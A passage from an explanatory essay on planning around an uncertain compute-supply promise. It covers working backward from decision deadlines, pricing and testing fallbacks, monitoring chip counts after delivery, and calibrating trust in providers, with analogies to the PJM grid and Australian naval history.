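The team should work backwards from the last date on which it can still change its mind. If the owner of the older machines needs six weeks' notice to keep them available for March, the real decision falls on 18 January. The earlier dates can then go in front of it:

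| Date | Evidence that has to arrive | What the team does if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October | A signed power agreement and an order number for the chips | Starts adapting its tests to the new chips |
| 1 December | Power at the site and 500 chips running | Moves a small real job onto them |
| 18 January | A pass from the independent engineer | Gives up the old booking |
| 1 March | A completed acceptance test | Starts the full set of tests |

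If the evidence doesn't arrive by the date, the team doesn't commit and keeps what it has, without needing to prove that the provider is in trouble. The team should write this rule down in October and give the decision to somebody whose own launch doesn't depend on it, because in January, after months of work on the new cluster, people will find reasons to accept a promising email instead of a test result. Emergent's customers had no such rule to stop them after a bad inspection.

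A fallback makes the decision easier by reducing L. Suppose a third company will hold some machines in reserve for $0.5 million, and using them would cut the loss from $20 million to $7.5 million. The threshold falls from 80% to 60%, and the team could commit at 70% without any check:

| Plan | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Rely on the promise alone | −$2.5 million |
| Pay for the fallback, then rely | $0.75 million |
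| Check, then rely after a pass | $1.95 million, less the cost of the check |
| Check, and pay for the fallback after a pass | about $2.4 million, less the cost of the check |

An untested fallback may be worth little, as the idle plants in Elliott show. The team should run a real job on the reserve machines before it needs them, using its own data and software, and repeat the run about once a month. It should also measure how long it takes to move work to those machines.

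The reserve must not depend on what it is supposed to replace. PJM normally pumps water uphill at night to generate power the next morning. On the night of 23 December it had too little electricity to refill the ponds, partly because so many other plants were down, so it had very little of this reserve for the worst morning of the storm. Neighbouring grids were short of power during the same hours. A reserve contract with a cloud company has the same fault if, in March, the company would also be serving every other customer whose promised compute had not arrived.

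A good fallback can work without extra machines. The team can rank its tests by importance, so that it runs the most important ones first and knows which to drop. It can also agree with the company's leadership in advance to delay the launch if a particular set of tests is unfinished. That may be the fallback that takes the fewest resources, but it is another promise, so the team should get it in writing from someone who has the power to delay the launch.

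### After the chips arrive

Delivery resolves only the uncertainty about the opening date. The 92% and 80% figures cover what happens afterwards, and both can get worse. SpaceX, for example, will soon be able to leave on 90 days' notice, even if it has delivered perfectly up to then.

The team should therefore log how many chips it can use each day and compare the figure with its plan. It might set two thresholds. If the count stays below 6,500 for a week, the team asks the provider for an explanation and a repair date. If the count stays below 5,000, the team starts moving the most important tests to the fallback without waiting for the explanation. Without thresholds, a slow decline is easy to ignore because no single day looks much worse than the one before.

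The earlier estimates need updating too. If the developer takes back 30% of the chips in the first month instead of the estimated 20%, the next plan should start from about 6,100 chips, even if everyone says the month was unusual.

### The costs of checking and of too much doubt

Sometimes there isn't time for a check. The formula already accounts for this by subtracting the cost of delay from the value of the check. If waiting for the engineer costs the team $1 million, the check is still worth paying up to another $0.95 million for. If waiting costs $3 million, the team should skip the check and keep the old booking, or pay for a fallback. The team can also avoid much of the delay by adapting its software during the inspection, since that work is easy to undo.

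Partners may take a check as an insult. Australia's naval adviser argued against his own colleague's doubts about the fleet for Singapore, and a small company might hesitate to question a supplier that it can't replace. It helps to apply the same checks to every provider and to put them in the first draft of the contract, before anyone has reason for suspicion. A reliable provider also gains from being checked, because the team would not have relied on it at 70% but does after it passes. Direct questions don't have to end a partnership either. Australia's alliance with Britain survived the ones Stanley Bruce asked in 1939.

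Secrecy is harder to deal with, because a provider can't show one customer another's contract, and drawings of a secure building are useful to a thief. An auditor can often see the material and report only whether the site has power or whether the provider has reserved enough machines. Some evidence will still be unavailable for good reasons. The team shouldn't treat that as proof of bad faith, but it can't raise its estimate based on a document that no outsider has seen. It should keep its estimate at 70% and commit less to plans that depend on the promise.

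A team can also lose out by doubting too much. If L were only as large as G, a team that turned down every promise with a 70% chance of being kept would give up 0.4G each time on average. Even the good check in the example loses some of these gains, because it wrongly rejects one in ten of the clusters that would have opened on time. And if every buyer reacts to unreliable providers by ordering 50% more than it needs, the queues get longer and nobody can tell which orders are real. Something like this seems to have happened with requests for grid connections in Texas.

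The team can find out whether it is too trusting or too suspicious by writing down how likely it thinks each promise is to be kept on time, then checking which ones were. About seven in ten of the promises it rated at 70% should be. If nine in ten are, the team has been turning away help it could have used. The comparison needs a few dozen promises to be informative, so a company that pools its teams' forecasts will learn sooner than a single team could.
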